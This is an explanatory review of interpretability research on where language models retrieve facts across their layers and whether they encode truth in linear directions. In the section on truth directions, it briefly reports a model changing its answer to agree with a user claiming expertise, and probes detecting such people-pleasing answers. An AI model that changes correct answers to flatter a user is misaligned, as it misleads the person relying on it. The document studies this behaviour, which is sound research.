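A model must combine "Eiffel" with "Tower" before it can look up the Eiffel Tower's attributes, which limits how early in the network the lookup can happen. In a series of posts on how models recall facts, researchers at Google DeepMind propose that the early layers build a single representation of the whole name at its last token, and that attributes are linearly readable from it. This seemed to be most of what the early layers did. For example, adding "Mr" before "Michael Jordan" made little difference to the activations.

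They then tested the broader idea that the first 10–20% of layers mostly process nearby tokens, whatever the text is about. They took arbitrary passages, deleted everything except the five most recent tokens, and compared the residual stream at the last token with and without the deleted text. The similarity was very high in the earliest layers, fell gradually until about layer 10, and changed little after that. It was never perfect, so even the lowest layers use some information from further back.

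The early layers use neighbouring tokens. When the researchers kept only the current token, the similarity was much lower, even after the first layer. This answers the possible objection that deleting other tokens makes little difference only because the stream in a low layer has hardly changed from the current token's own vector. If a name has several tokens, its attributes are therefore unlikely to be found in the very first layers. For example, a model represented Diana, Princess of Wales, only in layer 6.

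### Problems with locating a fact

Causal tracing doesn't always point to the middle layers. Gao (2026), in *MechLens*, repeated it on two small models and scored each layer by how far restoring it undid the damage:

score = (error with noise − error after restoring the layer) / error with noise,

where the error is the difference between the model's predictions and its original ones. In Pythia-1.4B, the MLP in the very first layer had the highest score for all eight prompts, between 0.66 and 0.99. This doesn't necessarily mean that the first layer stores the facts. Restoring a state so close to the noise may simply repair the name before the damage spreads.

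Gao also measured the distance between the average activations for correct and for hallucinated answers. In all three models tested, this distance was largest in the last five layers, at the opposite end of the network from the previous result. But the residual stream grows as layers add to it, so distances within it tend to grow too. Gao divided the distances by the largest one, which doesn't correct for this growth.

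Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) found in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* that causal tracing, a method meant to locate where a model stores a fact, did not predict which layers could be edited successfully. Edits at many different layers could change the same fact. Sharma, Ash and Misra (2023), in *The Truth is in There*, describe this as evidence that models store facts in fragments across their layers.

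However, an edit can succeed in a layer that never held the fact. Every layer adds to the same residual stream, so a changed weight in layer 5 or layer 15 might write "Rome" at the token "Tower" strongly enough to outweigh what the other layers contribute. Causal tracing locates states that carry the information, while editing locates places where new information can override it. Neither method is enough to determine whether a model stores a fact once or several times.

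### Answers that appear only in the last layer

Gao's main result seems to contradict the idea that models recall facts early. Gao applied the logit lens to models from five families on the 817 questions of TruthfulQA, a benchmark that tests whether models repeat common misconceptions. For each question, Gao recorded the earliest layer at which the first token of the correct answer ranked among the top ten predictions. If this never happened before the last layer, Gao recorded the last layer.

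| Model | Layers | Average depth of the answer | Answers assigned to the last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-6.9B | 32 | 96.2% | 93.4% |
| Gemma-7B | 28 | 97.7% | 89.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 28 | 97.5% | 85.9% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 48 | 95.8% | 77.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 32 | 91.9% | 71.0% |
| Mistral-7B | 32 | 82.3% | 27.1% |

The result doesn't depend much on the top-ten cutoff. In Qwen2.5-7B, 64.7% of the answers stayed outside even the top 100 until the last layer. On 1,200 questions from the MMLU exam, 98.2% of that model's answers stayed outside the top ten.

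These percentages probably overstate how many facts appear late, because an answer that stays outside the top ten in every layer still counts as a last-layer answer. Gao does not report removing such cases, and the three models tested on the multiple-choice version chose the correct answer only 19–22% of the time.

As a control, Gao made the same measurement while the models judged whether a text was positive or negative. Pythia and Gemma can't do this task without examples, and the measure assigned 100% of their answers to the last layer. For Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral, which can do it, the figures were 0.5% and 2.0%. A score near 100% can therefore mean that a model doesn't have the answer. Gao concludes that late answers are specific to factual recall, but the same contrast would appear if the measure mainly separated questions that a model can answer from those it can't.

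Relying on the first token is another weakness. Many of TruthfulQA's reference answers are full sentences, so the first token may be a word such as "The" or "No", which reveals little of the fact. However, Gao checked 100 answers and found that later tokens gave similar results.

Gao repeated the measurement on Qwen2.5-7B with a tuned lens, in case the logit lens was missing something. The share of answers that first entered the top ten at the last layer was almost the same, at 85.7%. But the average layer of entry fell from 27.3 to 25.1, so the other answers must have entered at about layer 23 on average with the logit lens and about layer 8 with the tuned lens. Some of these early entries may be common opening words that the tuned lens predicts, not facts that the model has retrieved.

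Answers to questions about logical falsehoods became readable at layer 22.1 of 28 on average, while every answer in history, psychology and weather counted as a last-layer answer. Gao suggests that models can compute the logical answers in the middle layers but must retrieve the others from memory. Further training to follow instructions lowered the share of last-layer answers in Qwen2.5-7B from 85.9% to 37.3%, although the average depth was still 91%. The answers may have moved to lower layers, or the model may have become more likely to give the correct answer in the expected form.

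### An entity's attributes and the final answer

Even if Gao's percentages are too high, many answers probably do become visible only near the final layer. This is compatible with the earlier account of recall, because Geva and colleagues describe attributes at the subject's name, while the logit lens in *MechLens* shows the prediction for the next word. Paris could be among the tower's attributes at "Tower" in layer 10 while the top predictions at the end of the prompt are still "the" and "a". As Gao points out, if attention heads extract the attribute in higher layers, the answer should appear late.

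Gao also removed attention heads one at a time from the layer where each answer appeared, and no head mattered much more than the others. This doesn't rule out extraction by particular heads, because those heads could be in lower layers.

Yu, Belinkov and Ananiadou (2025), in *Back Attention*, followed both stages in Llama 2 7B, which has 32 layers. They used 889 prompts such as "Mozart's mother is", to which the answer is Maria. For each neuron in the upper layers, they calculated how much its output raised the probability of the answer:

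importance = log p(answer, with the neuron added) − log p(answer, without it).

Neurons in lower layers usually don't promote the answer directly, so Yu and colleagues scored them by how strongly they activated the important neurons above.

At the token "Mozart", layers 7 to 20 gathered features of Mozart. These features can include both his mother, Maria, and his father, Leopold, but the model can't yet favour either, because the activations at "Mozart" are the same whether the next word is "mother" or "father". At "mother" and at the end of the prompt, layers 20 to 31 combined the features with the relation, and the model then began to favour Maria over Leopold.

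Gao's results therefore don't count against the hypothesis, which concerns intermediate facts, not final answers. It is more relevant that Llama 2 singles out Mozart's mother only in its upper layers. For a question about her spouse, she is the bridge entity, and few layers remain for finding the spouse.

### Two-hop questions in pretrained models

In *Hopping Too Late*, Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024) propose an explanation for why pretrained models often fail to combine two facts they have stored. They suggest that models store most of their facts in the lower layers, so if a model retrieves the first fact late, processing has already passed the layers where the second is probably stored.

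Yu and colleagues examined such failures with prompts like "Mozart's mother's spouse is". They chose 568 cases in which all the entities were people and compared how Llama 2 ranked three candidates. The correct answer, Leopold in this example, came first in 52.3% of cases. The bridge entity, Maria, came first in 42.4%, and the first person's spouse, Constanze, in 5.3%. These are not ordinary accuracy scores, because Llama 2 ranked only three names on a filtered set of questions. On the two-hop test they used later, the newer Llama 3 8B answered 11.5% of the questions correctly.

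When the model wrongly ranked the bridge entity first, its answer depended more on the upper layers at "mother". The word "spouse" comes later in the prompt, so the activations at "mother" are the same as in the simpler question about Mozart's mother. The upper layers therefore promote Maria as the answer. When attention carries this information to the end of the prompt, in around layer 28, it activates some of the weights in layers 28 to 31 that link Maria to her spouse, but it raises the probability of "Maria" more than that of her spouse's name.

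Yu and colleagues therefore agree only partly with Biran and colleagues. In their account, the upper layers hold facts that the second hop can use, but these facts have too little effect on the answer.

The second hop is probably so difficult because the model has too few layers to do both lookups in sequence. Even if Maria were available at layer 20, looking up her features and then her spouse in the same way as for Mozart would take about 24 more layers, for a total of about 44, and Llama 2 7B has only 32. When it answers correctly, it must be doing some of the work in parallel, using extra copies of facts in its upper layers, or skipping the bridge entity. Maria's spouse, Leopold, is also Mozart's father, so a model could find him among Mozart's own attributes. Yu and colleagues removed the shortcuts they identified, but this example shows how difficult it is to exclude them all.

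Word order also affects when a model can start applying the relations in a question. In "The spouse of the mother of Mozart is", both relations come before the name, so the model can begin to apply them when it reaches the name. In "Mozart's mother's spouse is", the name comes first. Yu and colleagues describe this second form as harder, with lower accuracy. The same weights can therefore encode the bridge entity, here Mozart's mother, at different points depending on the phrasing.

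### Letting lower layers read from higher ones

To give the second hop more layers to work with, Yu and colleagues added a step they call back attention. The model first processes the prompt as usual. A new attention module then reads the activations from the higher layers and adds the result to the input of a lower layer, and the model runs again. If the first pass has identified Maria in layer 28, the second pass can use that result in layer 6.

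Adding back attention at layer 6 raised Llama 3 8B's accuracy on the two-hop test from 11.5% to 47.8%. Three other models started between 6.5% and 8.8% and rose to between 37.0% and 42.7%. Yu and colleagues found that on the Mozart question, the new module attended mainly to layers 27 to 30 at "mother", as their explanation predicts.

A test on sums of three numbers also suggests that the number of remaining layers matters. The original Llama 7B answered 67.1% of the sums correctly. Yu and colleagues then added a back attention module to one layer at a time. Accuracy reached 93.2% with the module at layer 6 and fell steadily as they moved it to higher layers. Results for layers 0 to 5 varied a lot.

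Some of the improvement could come from training alone. Each model's accuracy was measured before any training on the task and again after back attention was trained on it, so the scores don't show how much training an ordinary module of the same size would have improved accuracy. A second pass also takes more computation.

The results still support the view that these models identify the bridge entity in layers too late to make good use of it. This is evidence against a strong form of the hypothesis, in which ordinary pretraining is enough to move the first hop into the early layers. All the models had 8 billion parameters or fewer, so larger ones may behave differently.

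### Spreading the same work over more layers

Csordás and colleagues conclude that Qwen 2.5 14B mostly performs the same kind of computation as the 1.5-billion-parameter version, but in smaller steps. They trained linear maps to predict the activations in each layer of the larger model from those in each layer of the smaller one. The predictions worked best between layers at the same relative depth, so the middle of the small model matched the middle of the large one. This suggests that the larger model spreads fact retrieval over more layers, rather than finishing it in the same number of layers as the smaller model and using the rest for further steps.

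Gao's figures show a similar pattern, with answers appearing on average at 97.5% of the depth in the 28-layer Qwen model and 95.8% in the 48-layer one. Retrieval spread out in the same way in Massoli and colleagues' looped models.

Csordás and colleagues' finding that extra hops don't lead a model to use more depth relies on a depth score:

depth score = Σ (layer number × importance of the layer) / Σ (importance of the layer).

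A layer's importance is again how much skipping it affects later tokens. If only layers 10 and 40 mattered, with importances of 3 and 1, the score would be (30 + 40) / 4 = 17.5. The score did not rise with the difficulty of competition mathematics problems either. The researchers tested 20 examples at each level, so they could have missed a small effect like the one in Curth and colleagues' family stories.

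The fixed use of depth may come from how these models learn. Csordás and colleagues found that models with 244 million parameters, trained only on mathematics problems, used more depth for later steps. The effect was stronger when the model shared weights between layers, and when training covered only the answers, not the questions. A Llama model fine-tuned on the same kind of problem mostly kept its old pattern. This exploratory test used only four examples, but its results fit the evidence from small two-hop models that training affects how a network arranges its steps.

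Csordás and colleagues also suggest that the width of the residual stream may limit these models. If the upper half of the layers doesn't build on its own intermediate results, all the information it needs must already be in the stream by the middle of the network, and a narrow stream might not have room for it. They did not test this by changing the width.

### Removing detail from finished models

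Another way to find the layers that facts depend on is to simplify a finished model's weights and see what it can still recall. Sharma and colleagues did this by reducing the rank of individual weight matrices. Any weight matrix W equals a sum of simple components, which we can put in order of strength:

W = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + σ₃u₃v₃ᵀ + …,

where u and v are vectors and the strengths σ get smaller. Keeping only the strongest components gives a simpler approximation. For a matrix with 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns, ten components take about 20,000 numbers instead of a million.

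In GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, simplifying the MLPs in early layers made factual recall worse, but simplifying those from around layer 20 onward often improved it. The best change to a single layer raised accuracy on short factual questions from 13.1% to 24.0% without further training. The largest gains were for facts that appeared rarely in the training data.

Sharma and colleagues also examined the weak components they had removed. Before the removal, the model had often answered these questions with a common word such as "the" or "of". When they kept only the weak components, it gave either a common word or a wrong answer of the right type. They suggest that these components had been interfering with a fact that the model already stored.

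This result doesn't show that the model had retrieved the fact before layer 20, because the simplified layers keep their strongest components, which may be the ones that retrieve it. The improvement was much smaller in Llama 2, from 35.6% to 37.6%. On HotPotQA, where questions typically require combining two facts, accuracy changed by less than one percentage point in all three models tested.

Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2026), in *Beyond Variance*, found a different pattern when they compressed the activations of Mistral-7B. They started with a standard method that keeps the directions in which the activations vary most. Halving the number of directions in a single layer hurt factual recall most in layers 15 to 25 of 32. For some of these layers, accuracy fell from 54.1% to below 30%.

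Their own method instead keeps the directions in which an error would affect the loss most. It chooses a compression P that minimises the average of

(g · (x − Px))²,

where x is the activations, Px is what remains after compression, and g is the gradient, which measures how sensitive the loss is to each direction. With this method, accuracy stayed above 45% even in the most sensitive layers. Facts can therefore depend on directions that vary little but have a strong effect on the output. A method that keeps only the most variable directions could miss such facts.

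With the standard method, accuracy fell by 18.2 percentage points for dates of birth and death, but by only 4.2 points for facts about which category something belongs to. Precise details that apply to one person may be harder to preserve than facts that many entities share.

The two studies report conflicting effects of simplifying the later layers, but they simplified them in different ways. Sharma and colleagues searched for the weight reduction that helped each model most, while Shihab and colleagues removed a fixed share of the activations. A layer can be sensitive to simplification because it stores a fact, retrieves it or only passes it on, and neither experiment separates these roles.

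### How recall develops during training

Snapshots from different stages of training show when a model changes how it recalls facts. In *Time Course MechInterp*, Hakimi, Modarressi and colleagues (2025) examined 40 snapshots of OLMo-7B and the finished model, using 160 facts about places and people. For each token of a sentence, they traced the prediction back through the network and kept the attention heads and MLPs that contributed more than a set amount.

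The model first reached 80% accuracy on questions whose answer was a place after about 100 billion training tokens, and on questions whose answer was a person's name after about 290 billion. The number of attention heads involved rose from 113 to 423 out of 1,024. Early in training, most of these heads contributed to all kinds of tokens. Later, more of them contributed only to one type of relation or to a single fact.

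Attention heads in layers 10 to 18 kept their roles more consistently than those in early and late layers. Heads that served a single fact changed most. Only about a fifth of them were the same in the finished model as in the last snapshot, though that snapshot came less than a third of the way through training. The MLPs seemed more stable, but this may be because Hakimi and colleagues treated each one as a single unit, which would have hidden changes among its thousands of neurons.

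The number of specialised heads grew during training, whereas we might expect it to fall if a growing shortage of parameters made the model share more of its machinery. This is weak evidence against sharing, because specialised heads could still read from a common representation of an entity. The change in heads could also have many causes besides storage, since the model is also learning new kinds of text and improving at prediction in general.

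### Why observation can't identify the cause

Suppose a model encodes a person's attributes at the last token of their name, in the lower and middle layers. It may do so because storing the facts once saves parameters, because later tokens can use the attributes only if they appear in early enough layers, or because the training text was varied, as in Allen-Zhu and Li's biographies. All three explanations predict the same activations, so examining a single trained model can't distinguish them.

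Comparing finished models doesn't show whether narrower communication between tokens leads to earlier answers, because the models differ in too many ways. Gao notes that answers appeared latest in Pythia and Gemma, whose attention heads each have their own keys and values. They appeared earlier in Qwen and Llama, which share keys and values between heads to save memory, and in Mistral, which also limits how far back attention can reach. But Qwen2.5-7B has half as many sets of keys and values as Llama-3.1-8B, and its answers appeared later. The models also had different training data, and Gao did not test the effect of attention separately.

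How short of storage these models are is just as hard to compare, because nobody knows how many bits of facts their training text contained or how much of their capacity other knowledge takes up. Even two models from the same family are hard to compare. If Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-14B learned from similar text, the smaller one should be under more pressure to save parameters, yet a larger share of its answers appeared only in the last layer (85.9% compared with 77.7%). But the larger model probably knows more of the answers, which would reduce that share wherever it stores them.

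## Whether models encode truth, and whether compression explains it

In its broadest form, the hypothesis is about truth in general, not particular facts such as who Bob's mother is. A language model learns to predict text, and some of that text is false, so it isn't obvious why the model would encode whether a statement is true.

### How encoding truth can save bits

Suppose every passage in the training data is either wholly true or wholly false, with equal probability. Each statement in a true passage gives the correct value, such as a country's capital, while each statement in a false passage gives one of 8 wrong values at random. Suppose also that the model has already stored all the correct values.

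If the model ignores the type of passage, its best prediction gives the correct value a probability of 1/2 and each wrong value 1/16. A correct value then costs 1 bit and a wrong one 4 bits. If the model has identified the type, a correct value costs nothing and a wrong one costs log₂ 8 = 3 bits. The average cost of a statement is therefore

without the passage type: ½ × 1 + ½ × 4 = 2.5 bits

with the passage type: ½ × 0 + ½ × 3 = 1.5 bits.

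By encoding a single variable, whether the passage is true, the model saves one bit on each statement after the first. The first statement takes 2.5 bits either way, and the model can infer the variable from it. For a passage of ten statements, the total falls from 25 bits to 16. The variable is like the choice of coin in the belief-state example, because it is hidden at first and affects everything that follows.

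If a proportion ρ of the passages is true, the saving per statement is

H₂(ρ) = −ρ log₂ ρ − (1 − ρ) log₂ (1 − ρ).

This is largest when half of the passages are true and falls to about 0.08 bits when 99% are true. There is no saving if the truth of one statement gives no information about the truth of the next.

The saving doesn't depend on the number of wrong values. If false passages always gave the same wrong capital for each country, a statement would take 1 bit to encode without the passage type and 0 bits with it. But the two kinds of passage would then differ only in which set of answers they used, and the prediction loss would not indicate which set was true.

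The model saves these bits on the text, not in its weights, so even a model under no compression pressure would benefit from encoding the variable.

### A small network that separates true from false

*Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2025) proposes that models encode truth because true statements tend to appear with other true statements, and false ones with other false ones. The paper calls this assumption the truth co-occurrence hypothesis.

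They looked for this pattern in 2,913 news articles in which annotators had labelled the events mentioned. About 2.1% of the events were labelled "certain-false", and two events from the same article both had this label about twice as often as expected by chance. This is weak support for the hypothesis, because such labels usually record whether a text presents an event as having happened. An article that correctly reports that a minister did not resign would also contain a "certain-false" event.

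The main experiment used a transformer with one attention layer, no MLP, and a normalisation step that rescales each vector to a standard length. Each training sequence had two subjects and two attributes, such as "capital of France, Paris, Churchill's nationality, British". With probability ρ both attributes were correct, and otherwise both were random.

In a simplified version of the network, Ravfogel and colleagues saw how the weights detect a false statement. At "capital of France", the attention layer adds the stored answer, Paris, and subtracts the subject. At "Paris", it adds the matching subject, the capital of France, and subtracts Paris. These contributions cancel when the statement is true. If "Rome" follows "capital of France", the layer adds Paris and the capital of Italy and subtracts Rome and the capital of France, so nothing cancels.

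A false statement therefore leaves a longer vector than a true one. Before the layer averages the contributions, the difference is

squared length if false − squared length if true = 2α₁α₂ + 2β₁β₂,

where the αs are the strengths of the two subject terms and the βs those of the two attribute terms. If all four strengths are 1, the difference is 4. Averaging over the two tokens reduces it to 1. In the simplest case, the rest of the vector has a squared length of 2, which gives a total of 2 for a true statement and 3 for a false one.

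Normalisation lets a linear probe detect this difference in length. If it rescales every vector to length 1, a component that had size 1 in both cases becomes 1/√2, or 0.71, after a true statement and 1/√3, or 0.58, after a false one. Ravfogel and colleagues prove that without normalisation, no linear probe could separate the two cases at the attribute's token. The rescaling also affects the next prediction. After a true statement it strengthens the signal for the stored answer, "British", and after a false one the network spreads its probability more widely.

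In the experiment that trained all the network's weights, with 512 subjects and 99% true sequences, learning had two phases. The network memorised the facts within about 1,000 batches, and at first it predicted the correct attribute even after a false statement. True and false sequences became linearly separable only after about 7,500 batches, or roughly a million examples, at about the same time as the network began to give the correct attribute less probability in false sequences. The mechanism requires this order, since the network can't compare "Rome" with a stored answer until it has stored one.

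The signal took longer to appear when 99.9% of sequences were true, but it still appeared, even though it saved only about 0.01 bits. It didn't appear when all sequences were true. In four of five runs with three layers, the network encoded the truth of the first statement at its attribute, then copied this information to the second subject in the next layer. It therefore encoded truth one token before using it.

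Ravfogel and colleagues also varied the network's width and the number of facts it had to memorise. Truth stayed linearly readable at the second subject in most combinations, but the narrowest networks, with 32 dimensions, were an exception. There was no sign that tighter limits on storage or activation width made a network more likely to encode truth.

### Checks on more realistic models

Ravfogel and colleagues then trained small transformers with MLPs on pairs of simple English statements, in which the statements were either both true or both false. These models also memorised the facts first and separated true from false later. Each model learned only one type of fact, such as where people work, so the experiment doesn't show whether a single signal would cover several types.

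In Llama 3 8B, a pretrained model, a linear classifier separated true from false statements with over 95% accuracy in all the middle and late layers. The model also assigned the correct answer about 4.6 times less probability after two false sentences than after two true ones. Adding the difference between the average activations for true and false statements to layer 11 tended to raise the probability of the correct answer, even after false sentences.

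They also examined snapshots of Pythia-6.9B from different stages of training. The probe was used to classify whether the preceding statements were true. Its score is the chance that it ranks a random true case above a random false one, so 0.5 is guessing, 1 is perfect and 0 is completely reversed. The last column shows how much more spread out the model's predictions were after false statements than after true ones, measured as a difference in entropy.

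| Training step | Facts completed correctly | Probe score | Extra entropy after false statements |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.6% | 0.47 | 0.005 |
| 3,000 | 24.2% | 0.59 | 0.22 |
| 20,000 | 65.5% | 0.75 | 0.36 |
| 80,000 | 82.2% | 0.80 | 0.42 |
| 143,000 | 87.5% | 0.83 | 0.52 |

The phases overlap here, perhaps because web text keeps introducing new facts during training. Ravfogel and colleagues found no evidence that normalisation creates the signal in Pythia, where the signal builds up gradually over many layers. A truth signal can therefore arise as it does in the small network, but it seems to arise differently in pretrained models.

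### Truth directions and how widely they apply

Researchers found truth directions in pretrained models before anyone explained them. In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) studied two 13-billion-parameter models using simple statements such as "The city of Zagreb is in Japan". Probes trained only on number comparisons were at least 92% accurate on statements about the meanings of Spanish words.

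Probes that separate true statements from false ones seem to detect more than how likely a statement is to appear in text. LLaMA-13B gave "Eighty-one is larger than eighty-two" a higher probability than "Eighty-one is larger than sixty-four", though only the second is true. Probes trained to separate likely from unlikely text also generally did poorly at telling true statements from false ones.

Another possibility is that the wording gives the answer away. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) tests this by training a classifier on the words alone. When trained on number comparisons and tested on Spanish, the classifier was 49% accurate, compared with 97% for the published probes on models with 13 and 70 billion parameters. So wording doesn't explain the probes' accuracy on this test.

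The same probes can fail badly on a closely related task. When trained only on "larger than" statements and tested on "smaller than" statements, the probe on the 13-billion-parameter model was 7% accurate, and the one on the 70-billion-parameter model was 55% accurate. The smaller model's probe may have been detecting whether the first number was larger, which matches truth for every "larger than" statement but is wrong for every "smaller than" statement. A probe trained on both kinds of statement can't rely on this shortcut.

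In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) tested how well probes transfer between more varied kinds of truth in Llama 3.3 70B: truth by definition, by observation, by logic, within a work of fiction, and by ordinary ethical standards. A probe trained on any one kind worked well on the others.

However, the probes scored about 0.55, little better than guessing, when the model changed its answer to agree with a user who claimed to be an expert. They also failed when the prompt asked the model to pretend to be dishonest, so that a true statement went against the user's expectations. A single probe trained on all the data did well in every case. So one direction covers all these cases, but training on one kind of truth may not find it.

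Ying and colleagues then removed the most general directions from the activations. New probes could still distinguish true statements from false ones within a single domain, but did little better than chance in other domains. Ying and colleagues conclude that models have both general and specialised truth directions. Training a model to act as an assistant also changes how these directions relate to each other. Probes trained on ordinary statements scored 0.74 at detecting answers changed to please the user in the original version of Llama 70B, but only 0.62 in the assistant version.

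### Whether the model uses these directions

Marks and Tegmark tested for a causal effect by giving the models a list of statements labelled TRUE or FALSE and asking for the next label. During processing, they added or subtracted a truth direction at a small group of tokens and layers. They measured the effect on false statements as

effect = (D with the change − D for false statements) / (D for true statements − D for false statements),

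where D is the average probability of "TRUE" minus that of "FALSE". An effect of 1 means that the model labels false statements as confidently true as it normally labels true ones. With a direction calculated from statements about cities and their negations, the effect on Spanish translations was 0.95 in LLaMA-13B. In the opposite test, the model's average response to true statements went from "TRUE" with 77% probability to "FALSE" with 92%.

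The direction clearly affects this task, but it may represent more than truth. A direction calculated in the same way from likely and unlikely text, with no factual statements, still had an effect of 0.61. When Marks and Tegmark fitted the directions with logistic regression instead, the likelihood direction's effect fell to 0.01, while the truth direction's was 0.66.

Ying and colleagues found that specialised directions increased the model's confidence in correct answers, but the most general direction slightly reduced it. They suggest that models may encode general truth without using it to produce truthful answers. This suggestion is compatible with Ravfogel and colleagues' results, because their direction came from statements about which languages people speak. It is harder to reconcile with the transfer Marks and Tegmark found from statements about cities to statements about Spanish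 words, though labelling a statement as true or false may use different information from answering a question.

A truth direction can also affect how a model interprets later statements. Schouten, Bloem and colleagues (2024), in *Truth-value judgment in language models*, gave Llama 2 a premise followed by a hypothesis, for example that New York is in the northern hemisphere and then that its shortest days are in December. On a set of school science questions, one probe gave hypotheses an average probability of 0.50 without premises, 0.92 after supporting premises and 0.10 after contradicting ones.

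They then shifted the activations of the premises along the truth direction in layers 8 to 14 of the 13-billion-parameter model. Making supporting premises appear less true reduced the probability of the hypotheses by up to about ten percentage points, so later processing uses some of what this direction encodes.

For probes trained without premises, an unrelated or scrambled premise often changed the result about as much as a relevant one. Training with premises reduced this effect but didn't remove it.

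### Objections to calling the signal a belief

Some researchers describe a truth direction as representing what the model believes. Levinstein and Herrmann questioned this in 2023, partly because the evidence was unreliable. According to Schouten and colleagues, Levinstein and Herrmann reproduced two earlier kinds of probe, and both failed on negated statements even when the training data included negations. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) disputes how general this failure is and suggests it depends more on the language model than on the probe.

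Their other objection would apply even to a probe that handled negation perfectly. Many properties of a statement coincide with truth in the data researchers use, and a probe might detect any of them instead of truth. For example, "Paris is in France" is both true and widely believed. "Goldfish have a three-second memory" is widely believed but false, so only statements of this kind can distinguish the two properties. Marks and Tegmark deliberately used uncontroversial statements, and acknowledge that they can't separate truth from common belief.

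Requiring a probe to be consistent doesn't ensure that it tracks truth. One well-known method looks for a direction that gives a statement and its negation probabilities adding up to 1. Truth satisfies this condition, but so does common opinion or the opinion of a person mentioned in the text. Schouten and colleagues cite later work proving that an arbitrary probe can satisfy the method's training objective equally well.

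The same ambiguity arises in the guarded diamond problem, where a reporter that reads the facts and one that simulates a person's beliefs give the same answers in every case people can check. It also arises in Ravfogel and colleagues' explanation, because they define the true attribute as the one that appears most often with its subject in training. A model that minimises prediction loss on such data encodes whether a passage agrees with the majority of its training text.

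### Whether training favours correct answers

In *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, Krestnikov (2026) tested whether models trained on contradictory answers come to prefer the correct ones. The experiments used transformers trained from scratch on 5,000 mathematics problems, each presented once with a correct solution and once with an incorrect one. The errors were random in some datasets and followed a single false rule in others, such as expanding a(b + c) as ab + c.

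The experiment was based on the idea that a learner biased towards the shortest description of its data should favour correct answers over random errors, because one rule covers all the correct answers, whereas each random error needs its own description. A consistent false rule should take about as long to describe as the correct one, so the learner should favour neither.

The usual way to measure a preference is to compare the probability of the correct answer with that of one wrong answer. This favours the correct answer whenever errors can take several forms. In the example with 8 wrong values, a model that only reproduces the frequencies in its training data assigns a probability of 1/2 to the correct value and 1/16 to each wrong value. The correct value is then eight times as probable as any single wrong value, although the wrong values together are as probable as the correct one.

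Krestnikov therefore added up the probability of every error that the data generator could have produced:

share = P(correct) / (P(correct) + sum of P(each possible error)).

A model that reproduces the training frequencies scores exactly 50%, no matter how many forms the errors can take. The table compares this share with two pairwise measures.

| Parameters | Random errors: share against all possible errors | Random errors: share against the one error in the data | Random errors: comparisons won | One false rule: share |
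|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 million | 18.6% | 65.5% | 71.7% | 43.5% |
| 12 million | 31.6% | 76.0% | 84.1% | 45.8% |
| 26 million | 44.1% | 80.3% | 89.2% | 46.4% |
| 86 million | 59.0% | 77.6% | 87.4% | 48.8% |

The largest of these models assigned 59.0% of the probability to correct answers, 9 points above the neutral level. The pairwise measures were 27.6 and 37.4 points above neutral, so they overstated the preference three- to fourfold. With a second dataset, a model of the same size assigned a similar share, 59.4%, to correct answers.

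The low shares in the smaller models don't show a preference for errors, because small models also give some probability to wrong answers that never appeared in training. When Krestnikov trained models on a related dataset with no errors, the correct share was 99.7% at 86 million parameters but only 64.1% at 3.5 million. A small preference for correct answers could therefore go unnoticed in the smaller models.

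Against a consistent false rule, the models showed no preference for the correct answer at any size. They favoured it in slightly under 50% of comparisons, mainly because the false solutions were a little shorter, and shorter texts tend to receive more probability. Among solutions of equal length, the largest model favoured the correct one 49.3% of the time. When one system was more common in training, the models favoured that system. They favoured the false system in 72% of comparisons when 60% of the training answers were false, and in 90% when 80% were false.

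### Two failed tests of compression

Krestnikov designed two further experiments to show that compression causes the preference for correct answers. One increased the number of false rules and chose among them at random for each problem. More rules should make the false answers harder to describe and so strengthen the preference. The correct answer won 47% of pairwise comparisons with one rule, 79% with two and 90% with ten, but this rise came from splitting the false probability among more answers. Its share against all possible errors was 47.9% with one rule, 47.8% with two and 38.7% with ten.

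The other experiment used a single false rule and lengthened its description by adding a table of 1, 4, 16 or 64 constants. In the 86-million-parameter model, the correct answer's share against the one error in the data rose from 55.6% to 71.8%, as the compression account predicts. Against all possible errors, the correct answer's share was 55.6%, 51.9%, 52.6% and 51.3% for the four table sizes. A model that hasn't learned the table spreads its probability over several wrong answers, which again makes the comparison with a single error look better.

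The first version of the paper presented the experiment with several rules as its main evidence for compression. In the current version, Krestnikov withdraws that interpretation, along with the claims that consistent errors push correct answers below chance and that the preference appears at every model size. Compression remains the motivation for the research, but these experiments did not measure it.

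The single-constant rule is also an exception to the main result. Although the rule is false and consistent, the correct answer had a share above 50% at every model size. Krestnikov has no tested explanation for this, but it may be relevant that the rule changes only the first multiplication and leaves the rest of the solution correct.

A further experiment suggests that predictability matters more than length of description. In models with 418 million to 3.08 billion parameters, correct answers had a share of 54.5–56.8% when the errors were random. When a digit in the problem determined which error appeared, the share fell to 43.1–44.7%, though the correct answer was still more probable than the error the digit selected. The lower share could reflect a shift towards the false answers or less confidence in the correct ones, and the saved results don't show which. A predictable choice of error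 also takes fewer bits to describe, so the result doesn't rule out a role for compression.

A shortage of parameters probably didn't cause the original preference. Each problem had about 12 possible random errors on average, so recording which one appeared takes about 3.6 bits per problem, or 18,000 bits for all 5,000 problems. Even the smallest model could store about 7 million bits at 2 bits per parameter. A simpler possibility, which Krestnikov didn't test, is that every correct solution trains the same general rule, while each random error has to be learned separately.

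These results suggest that models give higher probability to text with consistent structure than to text with unpredictable errors, rather than favouring truth as such. They are compatible with truth directions, because a model can encode whether a passage is true without giving true passages higher probability. In the example with 8 wrong values, the model gives true and false first statements equal probability and still saves one bit on every later statement.

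### How early in depth truth appears

In *The Geometry of Truth*, true and false statements become separable in the lower-middle layers of LLaMA-13B, and in later layers for more complicated statements. Activation patching suggests that the model computes truth in layers 7 to 13, at the token that ends the statement. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) trained a separate probe at each of the 32 layers of Llama 3.1 8B to follow this development more closely.

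From layer 4 onward, their probes separated true from false statements such as "The city of Paris is in France" almost perfectly. But the probes from layers 4 to 10 gave almost completely reversed results on negated statements, such as "The city of Paris is not in Australia". These layers may encode whether the city and the country belong together, which is the same as truth for affirmative statements but the opposite for negated ones.

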